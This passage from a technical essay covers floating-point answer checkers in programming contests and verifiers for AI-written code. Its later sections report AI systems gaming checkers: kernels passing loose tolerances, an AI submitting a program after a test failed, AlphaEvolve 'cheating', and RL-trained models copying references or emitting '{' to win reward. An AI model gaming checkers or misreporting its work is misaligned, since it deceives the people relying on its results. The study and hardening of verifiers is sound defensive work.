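| testlib `doubleCompare` | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| `math.isclose` | no | no | no | yes | no |
| NumPy `isclose` | no | no | no | yes | no |
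| NumPy `assert_allclose` | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Boost `relative_difference` ≤ eps | no | no | no | yes | no |
| JUnit `assertEquals` with a tolerance | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| O'Sullivan | no | no | no | no | no |
| libcerf | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| COMPAS | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cantera 2.1.2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first eight routines all reject NaN and infinity when the expected answer is 2. They differ only when the expected answer is also NaN or infinity, so the choice among them matters little if the setter keeps those values out of the answer file.

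### Compiler options that remove NaN tests

A correct comparison in the source code can still fail if the compiler doesn't follow IEEE 754. The `-ffast-math` option in GCC, a C and C++ compiler, gives up some of the standard's guarantees for speed. According to GCC's manual, it turns on `-ffinite-math-only`, which lets the compiler assume that no argument or result is NaN or infinite. The usual optimisation levels leave `-ffast-math` off, but `-Ofast` turns it on.

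If the compiler assumes that no value is NaN or infinite, `x != x` is always false, so it can delete the test and the rejection that depends on it. Calling `isnan(x)` or `isfinite(x)` doesn't help, because GCC can replace the first with "false" and the second with "true".

The accepting test isn't safe either if the compiler is allowed to assume that NaN never occurs. Under that assumption, "reject unless the error is at most eps" and "reject if the error is greater than eps" are equivalent, so the compiler may produce machine code for the second even if the author wrote the first, which rejects NaN. The result can change with the compiler version or with an edit elsewhere in the function, so one successful test with a NaN proves little.

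A setter can turn this option on by accident by starting a checker from a template that contains the line `#pragma GCC optimize("Ofast")`. Some contestants put this line at the top of every program, hoping to make it faster.

testlib has some protection against this. Its NaN test first makes ordinary comparisons, then copies the 64 bits of the float into an integer and compares them with the pattern that processors normally produce for NaN. It flips the sign and compares again, which covers the positive and negative versions. The integer comparison doesn't depend on floating-point rules. It would miss the other bit patterns that stand for NaN, of which there are about 9·10¹⁵, but an operation such as 0/0 doesn't normally produce them. The limit of 10³⁰⁰ is useful here as well. A compiler that assumes all numbers are finite could delete a test for values above the largest finite float, but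 it has to keep a test for values above 10³⁰⁰.

A checker's author can test all the patterns at once. A 64-bit float has 11 bits for its exponent, and all 11 are 1 only for infinities and NaNs:

```
uint64_t bits;
std::memcpy(&bits, &x, sizeof x);
if (((bits >> 52) & 0x7FF) == 0x7FF) reject();
```

It is simpler to compile the checker without these options. GCC sets the macro `__FINITE_MATH_ONLY__` to 1 when the assumption is on, so two more lines and an `#endif` can make the build fail:

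```
#if __FINITE_MATH_ONLY__
#error "compile this checker without -ffast-math"
#endif
```

### A hardened checker

The following Python checker combines the Kattis pattern with a finiteness test and an accepting test for each number:

```
import math, re

NUMBER = re.compile(
    r"[+-]?([0-9]*\.[0-9]+|[0-9]+\.?)([Ee][+-]?[0-9]+)?")

def read_numbers(text):
    values = []
    for token in text.split():
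        if not NUMBER.fullmatch(token):
            return None
        x = float(token)
        if not math.isfinite(x):
            return None
        values.append(x)
    return values

def check(output, answer, eps):
    expected = read_numbers(answer)
    if not expected:
        raise ValueError("bad answer file")
    submitted = read_numbers(output)
    if submitted is None or len(submitted) != len(expected):
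        return False
    for a, b in zip(submitted, expected):
        if not (abs(a - b) <= eps * max(1, abs(b))):
            return False
    return True
```

`read_numbers` returns `None` if any token is malformed or not finite. The checker uses it to read both the submission and the answer file. A bad submission fails, while a bad answer file stops the checker with an error. The loop tests each numerical error separately instead of keeping a running maximum, which could miss one.

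The table shows how this code and a careless checker handle nine outputs when the expected answers are 2 and 5 and eps is 10⁻⁶. The careless checker calls `float()` on every token, pairs the two lists with `zip`, and rejects only if an error is greater than eps times the larger of the two values.

| Output | Careless checker | Hardened checker | Reason for the hardened verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
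| nan nan | pass | fail | pattern |
| inf 5 | pass | fail | pattern |
| 1e999 5 | pass | fail | not finite |
| 1 with 400 zeros, then 5 | pass | fail | not finite |
| 0x1p1 5 | crash | fail | pattern |
| (empty) | pass | fail | count |
| 2 | pass | fail | count |
| 2 5 3 9 | pass | fail | count |
| 2.000001 5 | pass | pass | within tolerance |

The empty output passes the careless checker because `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list, so the loop never runs and the checker compares nothing. An author can fix every NaN problem and still miss this. testlib checks the number of values itself. It reports an unexpected end of file if the submission has too few numbers, and "Extra information in the output file" if it has too many.

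Some of the protections overlap, so a later edit to one line is less likely to make the checker exploitable. If the pattern were removed, `float()` would turn "nan" into NaN and the finiteness test would reject it. If the finiteness test were removed too, the accepting test would still reject NaN, and it would reject infinity because the tolerance depends only on the expected answer.

Each check also does something the others can't. The pattern rejects 1_0, which `float()` would read as 10 because Python permits underscores between digits. It uses `[0-9]` because `\d` also matches digits from other scripts, such as Arabic, which `float()` would convert. The finiteness test catches expected answers in the answer file that overflow to infinity. Without it, a second expected answer of 1e999 would make the tolerance infinite, and "2 42" would pass.

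In C++, a setter could replace the parsing step with fast_double_parser, a library that never produces NaN or infinity and uses a point as the decimal separator in every locale. But it follows JSON's number rules, so it refuses 001 and "0.", both of which the Kattis format allows. The checker would then reject a correct answer printed with a trailing point.

The last row of the table passes because an error of 10⁻⁶ is within the limit of 2·10⁻⁶. Parsing rules cannot establish whether that limit suits the problem. The code assumes that each position has one correct answer. A checker that instead computes distances or slopes from the submitted numbers also needs limits on the inputs and an accepting test on each computed value.

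## What contest setters and users have reported

On Codeforces, a "hack" is a test input that one contestant writes to break another contestant's program. Disputes about hacks usually concern weak tests. In August 2025, for example, djm03178 complained that six hacks from a contest were missing from its main tests, so hundreds of wrong programs had probably kept their points. A program that prints "nan" exploits the checker rather than weak tests and needs no special input.

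A faulty checker can also make a valid hack fail. Suppose a contestant finds an input that makes a rival's program divide 0 by 0 and print "nan". If the checker accepts this output as correct, the hack fails and the rival keeps the points.

### Warnings about NaN

OI Wiki's *Special Judge*, a page in a Chinese reference work for contest programmers, tells setters to watch for NaN when they compare floating-point numbers, because a badly written comparison lets a program pass just by printing NaN. The page names no problem where this happened and doesn't show the faulty code, so the warning may come from a real case or from reasoning about the arithmetic.

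The public evidence about NaN in contests consists of warnings and fixes. For example, testlib's changelog lists a NaN fix but no affected problem. No setter or contestant seems to have published a first-hand account of a named problem whose checker accepted "nan".

The only first-hand report about infinity comes from BluoCaroot, whose checker accepted outputs too large for a 64-bit float. BluoCaroot was still writing the problem, which the post doesn't name, on Polygon, the site where Codeforces setters prepare problems, so the fault was found before it could affect a contest. The post asks for a fix but doesn't give one.

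### OI Wiki's sample checkers

Setters who copy OI Wiki's own samples get some protection from NaN. The page has eleven samples, one for testlib and one for each of ten judging systems. All of them compare a single number with an expected answer and allow an error of less than 0.001. With the variables renamed and the file handling left out, most of them come down to this:

```
double a, b;
fscanf(output, "%lf", &a);
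fscanf(answer, "%lf", &b);
if (abs(a - b) < 1e-3) accept();
else reject();
```

The checker accepts an answer only if the comparison is true, so an answer whose error is NaN should fail. But nine of the eleven samples never check whether `fscanf` or `scanf` read a number.

`fscanf` returns the number of values it stored. If the output is empty or starts with "hello", it stores nothing and leaves `a` unchanged, whereas `strtod` would return 0. A C++ stream stores 0 for "hello" but, like `fscanf`, leaves the variable unchanged if the output is empty. The samples give `a` no starting value, so it contains whatever earlier code left in that part of memory. If that value is 0 or very close to 0, an empty output passes whenever the expected answer is within 0.001 of 0. C++ doesn't define the result of using a variable that was never given a value, so the verdict may change with the compiler or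 its settings.

The risk is easier to predict if a setter extends the sample to read several numbers in a loop. Suppose the expected answers are 5, 5 and 5, and a submission prints only one 5. The first read stores 5. The second and third fail and leave the 5 in place, so the checker accepts all three answers. The same happens with any run of expected answers that are close together.

OI Wiki advises setters to check that they read what they expected, though the reason it gives is that the checker might otherwise crash. The sample for HDOJ, a Chinese online judge, follows this advice by rejecting the output unless `scanf` returns 1. testlib's `readDouble` makes its own check. In the other nine samples, a setter can add the HDOJ condition. Setting `a` to NaN before each read would also work, because the accepting test then fails any output that leaves `a` unchanged.

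The ten samples that don't use testlib also have a weak point in their call to plain `abs`, without `std::`. C++ has an integer version of this function, inherited from C, and floating-point versions in the `std` namespace. The C++ standard lets each library decide whether the plain name includes the floating-point versions. With GCC's library, plain `abs` can refer to the integer version alone. If it does, the program drops the fractional part of the error before comparing it, so an error of 0.9 becomes 0 and passes.

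This can undo the protection against NaN as well. C++ doesn't define the conversion of NaN or infinity to an integer. On ordinary PC processors, the result is usually −2³¹, which has no positive counterpart among 32-bit integers. `abs` may therefore return it unchanged, and a negative number is less than 0.001. The table shows the verdicts for an expected answer of 2:

| Output | Floating-point `abs` | Integer `abs` |
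|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | fail | pass |
| 3 | fail | fail |
| nan | fail | undefined, may pass |
| 1e999 | fail | undefined, may pass |
| hello | depends on memory | depends on memory |

Writing `std::fabs` instead of `abs` removes the problem. A setter who tried only whole numbers, such as 3 and 100, would not notice it.

### Froggy Ford

The most specific public complaint about an overly lenient checker concerns a geometry problem. In *Problem 12552 Froggy Ford SPJ 有误* ("the special judge is wrong"), iloventh (2025) reported on 8 September that the online judge QOJ had accepted a submission that failed the first test on Codeforces Gym, a collection of past contests.

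The post includes a replacement checker, adapted from the Java checker of the original contest. Its code suggests what the problem asks. A frog crosses a river by jumping between stones, and the contestant adds one stone so that the longest jump becomes as short as possible. Several positions can be equally good, so comparing coordinates with the jury's would reject correct answers. The replacement works as follows:

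1. It reads the two coordinates of the new stone and rejects any extra text.
2. It rejects a stone outside the river, with a margin of 0.002, or one more than 10⁹ units along it in either direction.
3. It finds the crossing with the shortest possible longest jump, first with the jury's stone and then with the contestant's.
4. It accepts if the two jump lengths differ by at most 0.002.
5. If the contestant's jump is longer, the verdict is "wrong answer". If it is shorter, the checker reports a failure on the setters' side, because the jury's stone was not the best.

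iloventh doesn't say what QOJ's checker did wrong, and the post has no replies. The old checker may have skipped one of these steps, made a mistake in the search or allowed too large an error. The cause could also lie outside the checker. The program needed file input and output on Gym, and an error there would show up on the first test too. The post therefore shows that two judges disagreed about one program, but it doesn't establish the fault. Nothing in it points to NaN or infinity.

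The replacement rejects a stone if its coordinate is below one limit or above another, and a NaN would pass that test. This is safe only because testlib refuses NaN when it reads the number. The final comparison instead accepts only if its condition is true.

The search also takes a shortcut by starting with *w*/2 as the best longest jump so far, where *w* is the river's width, so it scores every worse crossing as *w*/2. If a test had no existing stones, the only right answer would be the middle of the river, but the checker would accept a stone anywhere in it. One existing stone strictly between the banks prevents this. Because the existing stones have whole-number coordinates, either the best crossing's longest jump is then at least 0.5 shorter than *w*/2, or all positions for the new stone are equally good.

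In *The checker has been updated*, Milmon (2026) explained a later case on QOJ, where a checker received the contestant's output and the answer file in the wrong order, so it accepted "-1" on every test that had a valid solution. Presumably "-1" was the agreed output for "no solution", and the checker treated the contestant's output as the jury's answer. QOJ replaced the checker and rejudged all submissions. The same mistake with NumPy's `isclose` formula makes a checker accept infinity, although the QOJ fault had nothing to do with floating-point numbers.

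### Wrong stored answers on Kattis

A sound comparison still gives wrong verdicts if the stored answer is wrong. The best-documented example is *Rationalization*, the Kattis problem that xiaowuc1 questioned on Codeforces. The right answer is the fraction between *C* − *F* and *C* + *F* with the smallest numerator.

xiaowuc1's program avoided rounding altogether. It multiplied *C* and *F* by powers of ten until both were whole numbers, then worked only with integers. Kattis gave it 60 points and rejected it in the last group of tests. Another user's solution, based on continued fractions, failed on the same test, number 77, as did something close to a brute-force search.

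In test 77, *C* is 7.80212 and *F* is 0.0000000684. The careful programs printed 133229/17076. The stored answer was 131021/16793, which has a smaller numerator but lies about 7·10⁻¹⁰ below the permitted range. A program that used ordinary floats and lowered the bottom of the range by 10⁻⁹ printed the stored answer and passed. xiaowuc1's exact program also passed once it had a special case to print the wrong fraction for this test.

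One of the problem's setters then explained in the thread that the reference solution accidentally contained an error margin of 10⁻⁹. A single programmer had written all the reference solutions, so they had the same margin and agreed with one another. The setters discovered the mistake during the original competition and corrected their own files, but they didn't tell Kattis, which installed the old version. They later noticed that the problem had an unusually high difficulty rating. They promised to have several people write solutions for future contests.

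A different tolerance would not have prevented this, because the answers are pairs of integers. The checker compared them correctly but still rejected the right pair and accepted the wrong one.

The thread also contains a second, weaker case. A commenter adapted an official solution to *Dice and Ladders*, another Kattis problem. The program passed with 64-bit floats but failed on test 16 of 17 when the commenter switched to `long double`, a C++ type that is more precise on many machines. The stored answer probably contains a rounding error larger than the tolerance, so that only a program with the same error can match it. But the thread doesn't include the stored answer or either program's output for that test, and changing the type can introduce other bugs, for example in how the program prints the number. A commenter had reported the issue to Kattis in February 2022 and saw no sign of a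 correction.

xiaowuc1 had been suspicious of floating-point problems on Kattis before this. In one geometry problem, all the reference solutions treat three points as lying on a line if the path through them turns by at most 10⁻⁹ degrees. A program that tests the condition exactly may disagree with them.

### Problems that lost their tolerance

Some complaints concern judges that host problems from other contests. In *Kitchen Robot* (2021), a post on the online judge Eolymp, a user found that changing the number of decimals printed made some tests pass and others fail. The user downloaded the original contest's tests and found that the first three answers had 14 digits while the answer to test 21 had 13. Eolymp was apparently comparing answers as text, so even a correct program would fail unless it printed the expected number of digits for each test. The user asked for a checker.

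A user of Tongji University's judge in China had similar trouble with a problem called *Appointment*. In *答案精度是否存在问题* ("Is there a problem with the precision of the answers?", 2025), the user reported that the output always differed from the stored answer by 10⁻⁷. The usual tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would have allowed that, so the judge was probably comparing text or using a much smaller tolerance. An administrator replied "fixed" 23 minutes later, without saying what had changed.

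Both are false rejects. An administrator who rushes a fix can turn them into false accepts by adding a home-made comparison with a rejecting test.

### How common the faults are

None of these posts gives a rate. They don't say how many checkers anyone examined, or how many turned out to be sound.

Most of the reports describe correct answers that a judge rejected, because people who lose points have a reason to investigate. fonmagnus, for example, posted after losing the last digits of a correct answer. Still, false rejects can go unreported for a long time. maroonrk described how testlib rejected an error exactly equal to eps, a fault that came to light only because a participant in an AtCoder contest pointed it out. maroonrk remarked that nobody had raised it before, despite the library's popularity. A false accept can stay hidden even longer, since the contestant may not know that the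 program printed "nan".

Contests that avoid floating-point answers can't produce such reports, so a lack of incidents at them is not evidence of how well setters write floating-point checkers. Horváth and Verhoeff wrote in 2003 that tasks at the International Olympiad in Informatics traditionally used only integers and text. An early version of *Bus Terminals*, a task from the 2002 olympiad, measured straight-line distances, which would have required programs to compare sums of square roots. The organisers switched to distances along a grid, which are whole numbers.

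An online judge could measure how common the fault is by submitting a program that prints only "nan" to every problem with a numeric tolerance, repeating the test with "inf" and 1e999, and counting how many checkers accept each one. For problems with several numbers per test, the program would have to print the right number of values. To find out whether anyone had benefited, the judge could search the outputs of accepted submissions for these strings, or rerun the submissions if it hadn't kept their outputs. Without such a count, the lack of named NaN cases could mean either that few contest checkers have the fault or that many do and nobody has looked.

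## Tests and observed cases with AI-written programs

Most of the published evidence on checkers for AI-written programs concerns GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A developer asks a language model for a faster version of a routine from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The checker runs both versions on random inputs and compares the output arrays number by number, usually with one call to `torch.allclose`.

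By default, this function follows NumPy's comparison rule, so it always rejects NaN and accepts infinity only when the other value is an infinity of the same sign. A kernel therefore can't pass by filling its output with NaN, but it can still pass with wrong finite numbers, or if it fails only on inputs the checker doesn't test.

### Planted faults

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) used faults chosen in advance to test the usual check. The test set had 24 kernels, some of them CPU programs standing in for GPU ones. Fifteen were correct, and nine contained a copying mistake of the kind language models make, such as a missing square root.

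The usual check ran each kernel at a single array size. Sarkar's check used 30 random cases for each of two number formats, 32-bit and 16-bit, and computed the expected answers in 64-bit arithmetic. It set a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and format, and it checked for NaN and infinity. The usual check passed all nine faulty kernels, while Sarkar's rejected all nine and passed the 15 correct ones. A repeat of the test on five GPU models, with one more faulty kernel and one more correct one, gave the same pattern.

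One of the faults shows why array size matters. To compute a softmax, a kernel takes *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. It works through a row in blocks of fixed size and fills any spare slots in the last block. The right filler is negative infinity, because *e* to that power is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel used 0, which adds 1 for every spare slot. For three scores of 0 in a block of four, it returns 1/4 each instead of 1/3.

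When the row fills its blocks exactly, there are no spare slots and the output is correct. The kernel failed none of 10 tests at regular sizes, 6 of 10 at awkward sizes and 13 of 30 at random sizes. A checker that tests only one regular size would miss this fault even with a tolerance of 0.

Some of the other verdicts are harder to explain. One faulty kernel that passed leaves out the factor of ½ in GELU, a common function in neural networks, so it returns twice the correct value, or about 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. Sarkar attributes such passes to a tolerance larger than the error, but doesn't give the usual check's tolerance. Even a tolerance of 10⁻², a common loose setting, would reject this kernel's output unless the inputs were tiny.

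The experiment provides little evidence about special values because none of the planted faults was a NaN or infinity fault, although the stricter check looked for them. Because the faults were planted, the nine-out-of-nine result doesn't estimate how often real model output gets past the usual check.

### Kernels that had already passed

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 model-written kernels that a public system had recorded as successful. They ran the usual check, with five random inputs and both tolerances at 10⁻², and then a set of stricter tests. The usual check passed 2,472 kernels, of which 1,487 failed at least one stricter test. Only 14 kernels failed the usual check but passed all the stricter tests. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers, 1,263 kernels still passed the usual check and failed the audit.

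The most common failure involved NaN but was not an exploit. Shah and Shrestha put NaNs and infinities into the input and required each kernel's output to have these values in the same places as PyTorch's. On this test, 868 kernels failed, typically by returning an ordinary number where PyTorch returned NaN or infinity. One likely cause is that `fmax` ignores a NaN when its other argument is a number, so a kernel that uses it to take the larger of 0 and *x* returns 0 when *x* is NaN.

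Whether this is a fault depends on what the kernel was for. Its author may never have meant to support such inputs, though Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch routine should behave like the original. Their headline figure is that 39.5% of the kernels were wrong regardless of the tolerance used, but this drops to 8.7% without the NaN and infinity test.

One kernel produced a NaN from ordinary numbers when its input contained values of a million. `allclose` rejects NaN, but the usual check missed the fault because its random inputs never triggered it.

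Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, tested kernels only on inputs that each task allows. They took two large collections of generated kernels and looked at those that six existing checkers accepted. Among the accepted kernels that the audit could decide, between 4.0% and 10.1% gave wrong output, depending on the checker. (Many more broke rules about calling library code, which comparing outputs can't detect.)

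The four checkers with a tolerance of 10⁻² had the highest false-accept rates, from 8.4% to 10.1%. KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks that allows 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers, had a rate of 4.1%, and robust-kbench, which allows 10⁻⁵, had a rate of 4.0%. The checkers differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that tightening a tolerance of 10⁻² removes some false accepts and that going below 10⁻⁴ removes few more.

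### A softmax check that accepts all zeros

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that an AI agent wrote for a KernelBench task ending in a softmax. The kernel appeared to run 104 times faster than PyTorch. The agent had requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the chip has, so the kernel read and wrote uninitialised memory and returned garbage. `torch.allclose` accepted this output with both tolerances set to 10⁻³.

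Each row of the output has 16,384 probabilities that add up to 1, so the average is 1/16,384, or about 0.000061. For an expected answer of that size, the largest permitted error is

0.001 + 0.001 · 0.000061 ≈ 0.001

The checker therefore accepts any value from about −0.00094 to 0.00106. A kernel that returned all zeros would be off by 0.000061 on an average output, which is one-sixteenth of the limit. It would fail only if some correct probability exceeded about 0.001. A kernel that returned 0.00106 everywhere would also pass on a row of average values, although its "probabilities" would add up to about 17.

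Wafer became suspicious because the reported running time implied a speed well above the chip's peak. Its fix is to run the kernel several times on the same input and require identical outputs. This catches garbage output that changes from run to run, but a kernel that always returned zeros would still pass.

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) found the same weakness in KernelBench's own softmax task. Each row has 393,216 entries, so the average probability is about 0.0000025, well below the tolerance of 0.0001. KernelBench accepted a kernel that skipped half of the output positions and another that shifted every value one position forward.

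The table applies the tolerances that Li and colleagues list, and the one from the case above, to a kernel that returns only zeros. Every correct probability is assumed to equal the average.

| Absolute and relative tolerance | Used by | All zeros, 16,384 entries | All zeros, 393,216 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | CUDA-Agent, KernelGYM, DeepReinforce, MusaCoder | pass | pass |
| 10⁻³ | the check in the case above | pass | pass |
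| 10⁻⁴ | KernelBench (32-bit) | pass | pass |
| 10⁻⁵ | robust-kbench | fail | pass |

A fixed tolerance smaller than 10⁻⁴ would reject the zeros, but it would also reject more correct programs. At 10⁻⁴, KernelBench already rejects a correct textbook matrix multiplication when it is used for a matrix-vector task, where its largest difference from PyTorch's result is 53.5. Martínez and Sorensen trace this difference to rounding, because the kernel and PyTorch's routine add the same products in different ways.

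Li and colleagues instead derive a tolerance from each task. They run the PyTorch routine in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, measure how far the results differ, and allow four times the 99th percentile of that difference. The relative tolerance is never below 10⁻⁵ and the absolute tolerance never below 10⁻⁸. Rounding errors in a long softmax are tiny, so the absolute tolerance should stay near its minimum, and an output of all zeros would fail at both row lengths. If the relative tolerance exceeds 10⁻³, or the PyTorch routine itself returns NaN or infinity, they treat the comparison as undecided. A kernel fails if it returns NaN where the expected answer is finite.

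Changing the tasks can also help. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the evaluation group METR had removed 43 KernelBench tasks with its own quality filters. Some had outputs so small that wrong answers could pass with a tolerance of 10⁻². Others had constant answers, such as the mean of a softmax, which is always 1 divided by the number of entries. Version 0.1 repaired or replaced many such tasks, but it also enlarged many arrays to make timings more reliable, which can make softmax outputs even smaller.

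### A wrong eigenvector with full reward

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an AI-written program received full reward although it could violate the condition stated in its task. The task gives a matrix *A* and asks for its largest eigenvalue *λ* and a matching eigenvector *v*, which satisfy *Av* = *λv*. The program must be faster than NumPy's routine, and `np.allclose` must accept *Av* and *λv* as equal.

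Sun and colleagues used a system of AI agents to look for inputs that break the program. After trying 4,083 arrays, it found this one (rounded here):

```
A = [ -5.4e23   -5.4e23 ]
    [ -0.53      0.93   ]
```

Write *a* and *b* for the two numbers in the top row. For a matrix of this size, the program uses the formula *v* = (*b*, *λ* − *a*), which is correct in exact arithmetic. The failure comes from rounding:

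1. The true *λ* differs from *a* by less than 1, but neighbouring 64-bit floats of this size are about 67 million apart. The stored *λ* therefore equals *a*.
2. *λ* − *a* is 0, and after scaling, *v* is (−1, 0).
3. The second entry of *Av* is 0.53, while the second entry of *λv* is 0.
4. With 0 as the reference value, only NumPy's default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸ counts, so `np.allclose` returns false.

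The problem was too little test data, not the tolerance, since the task's own comparison rejects this output. Both correctness tests reset the random seed to 0, so they used the same single matrix for each size from 2 to 10. The speed test generated 100 more matrices per size but never checked the results.

More matrices of the same kind would probably not have exposed the fault either, since the AI had tried 500 random matrices per size while working and found no failures. A later test that mixed very large and very small numbers did fail, but the AI submitted the program with the same formula anyway.

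Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the error is mild. A correct eigenvector is about (−1, −10⁻²⁴), so the program's second entry is off by 10⁻²⁴. Multiplying by the very large eigenvalue increases this error to about 0.5. A checker that measured the error relative to the length of *λv* would have accepted the answer, and many numerical analysts would consider that reasonable.

### Graders for contest-style problems

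Ordinary coding problems need graders that compare printed answers, as contest checkers do. The grader released in 2021 with APPS, a set of 10,000 Python problems, first checks for an exact match. If there is none, it tries to convert the output lines to numbers and compare them with `np.allclose`. That function rejects NaN, but its default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ also applies to whole numbers, so a slightly wrong count can pass when the correct answer is large. Other projects have reused the code, and uncorrected copies still have this fault.

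LiveCodeBench, a later collection of contest problems, has a grader that avoids this. When two lines differ as text, it converts their entries to Python's exact `Decimal` type and requires equal values. According to a comment in the code, this is because `np.isclose` treats 50000000000000000 and 50000000000000001 as equal. However, the stricter check rejects more correct programs. A program that prints 0.33333333 fails if the stored answer is 0.3333333333, so this grader suits only problems with exact answers.

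### Numerical slack in search systems

In search systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that look for mathematical objects, and the system builds on the highest-scoring ones. The search tends to find any flaw in the scoring code that raises scores.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One of their examples is a checker that should confirm that a quantity is positive everywhere but tests it only at separate points. A checker that tests a function from 0 to 1 at steps of 0.1, for instance, would accept cos(20π*x*), which is 1 at every tested point but −1 halfway between them. A smaller tolerance wouldn't help, because the values at the tested points are correct.

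Circle packing is a better test of whether these systems benefit from a tolerance. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that the checker in OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, allows each constraint to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶, while AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap.

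*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used OpenEvolve's looser checker for its main run and reached a total of 2.635983283, against 2.63586276 for AlphaEvolve. The checker's slack can't account for this lead of about 0.00012. Shrinking all 26 radii by 10⁻⁶ removes every violation the checker permits, so the slack adds at most 0.000026 to the total. Shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁸ was enough to make this solution exact.

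A second *ShinkaEvolve* run, under the exact checker, reached 2.635977709, which is 0.0000056 below the first result. Slack in the first checker could produce a gap that small, so results this close can be compared fairly only under the same checker.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, gives the general rule that percentage tolerances suit numerical agreement but are wrong for conditions where any failure proves an error, such as "no two circles overlap." The study also found 28 defects in its own checkers, of which 24 rejected correct programs and only two accepted incorrect ones.

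Several projects now make sure a result holds without any numerical tolerance before they announce it. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) used a checker that shared no code with the search program and allowed no overlap, then shrank the circles slightly to eliminate rounding artefacts. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) recomputed its final bound with exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the direction that keeps the bound valid.

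Rounding can matter even when no program exploits it. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), an audit of a search system found that floating-point logarithms could make a bound one step too small. For one input, the computed bound was 10,000 steps, but exact arithmetic requires 10,001. The project's released bounds did not change, and the project now rechecks each one with exact arithmetic.

### How training can raise the share of false accepts

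Unlike a search system, which keeps its best results, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* when this training makes false accepts more common. They assume a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Average reward depends only on *p*, so training can increase the reward even as *q* rises.

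In their analysis, two effects decide whether *q* grows. First, false accepts add to the reward themselves, and they add more when *q* is already large. Second, learning from correct answers has a side effect, because an update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour false accepts over correct answers, or correct answers over false accepts.

A small example shows the balance. Suppose the model has only three possible answers, one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected, with a separate adjustable score for each. Their formula then reduces to

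rate of change of log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

This is positive only if *q* is above one half. If "nan" made up a tenth of the accepted answers, it would become less common relative to the correct answer, even though both earn the same reward.

Real models don't adjust each answer separately, which may favour "nan" because the same program can print it for every problem, while a correct program has to differ each time. A model could plausibly learn to print "nan" on a few problems and then do the same on the rest, though nobody has measured this.

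Hard problems are also riskier, because if the model never solves a problem, every accepted answer is a false accept and *q* is 1 from the start. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write GPU kernels, describes this in smaller models that copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. When a model couldn't write a correct kernel, these copies were probably its only outputs that earned a reward.

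The training method made this worse by scaling each reward against those of the other attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and rewards are 0 or 1. If eight attempts pass, each passing reward is one standard deviation above the mean. If only one passes, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so training reinforces that attempt almost four times as strongly.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted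 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

With that mixture, *q* is one half, the value at which the three-answer example would not change. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than applying the rules, which would have shifted the training toward copying. The exploit was unusually easy to find in this experiment, so the result shows how far the process can go but not how often it starts. When Moya and colleagues also used the true verdicts on a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training, 95.2% of the test answers were correct.

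*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar case in which the checker for mathematical answers was a fine-tuned language model. After about 450 training steps, the checker's rewards diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, a stronger model used as the judge. The model in training had learned to output a single character such as "{" or long meaningless text. With a rule-based checker, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts.

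Reward figures alone can't reveal such a failure. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, unless it includes information about correctness from outside the checker. That information is easy to get for special values, because if every expected answer is finite, any accepted NaN or infinity is a false accept.

No published study appears to have measured NaN exploits arising in training. The training experiments described here involved digit sequences, GPU kernels and mathematical answers, and none reports a NaN or infinity that passed a checker. The idea that a model would learn to print "nan" is still a prediction, based on floating-point arithmetic and on how other false accepts have spread.
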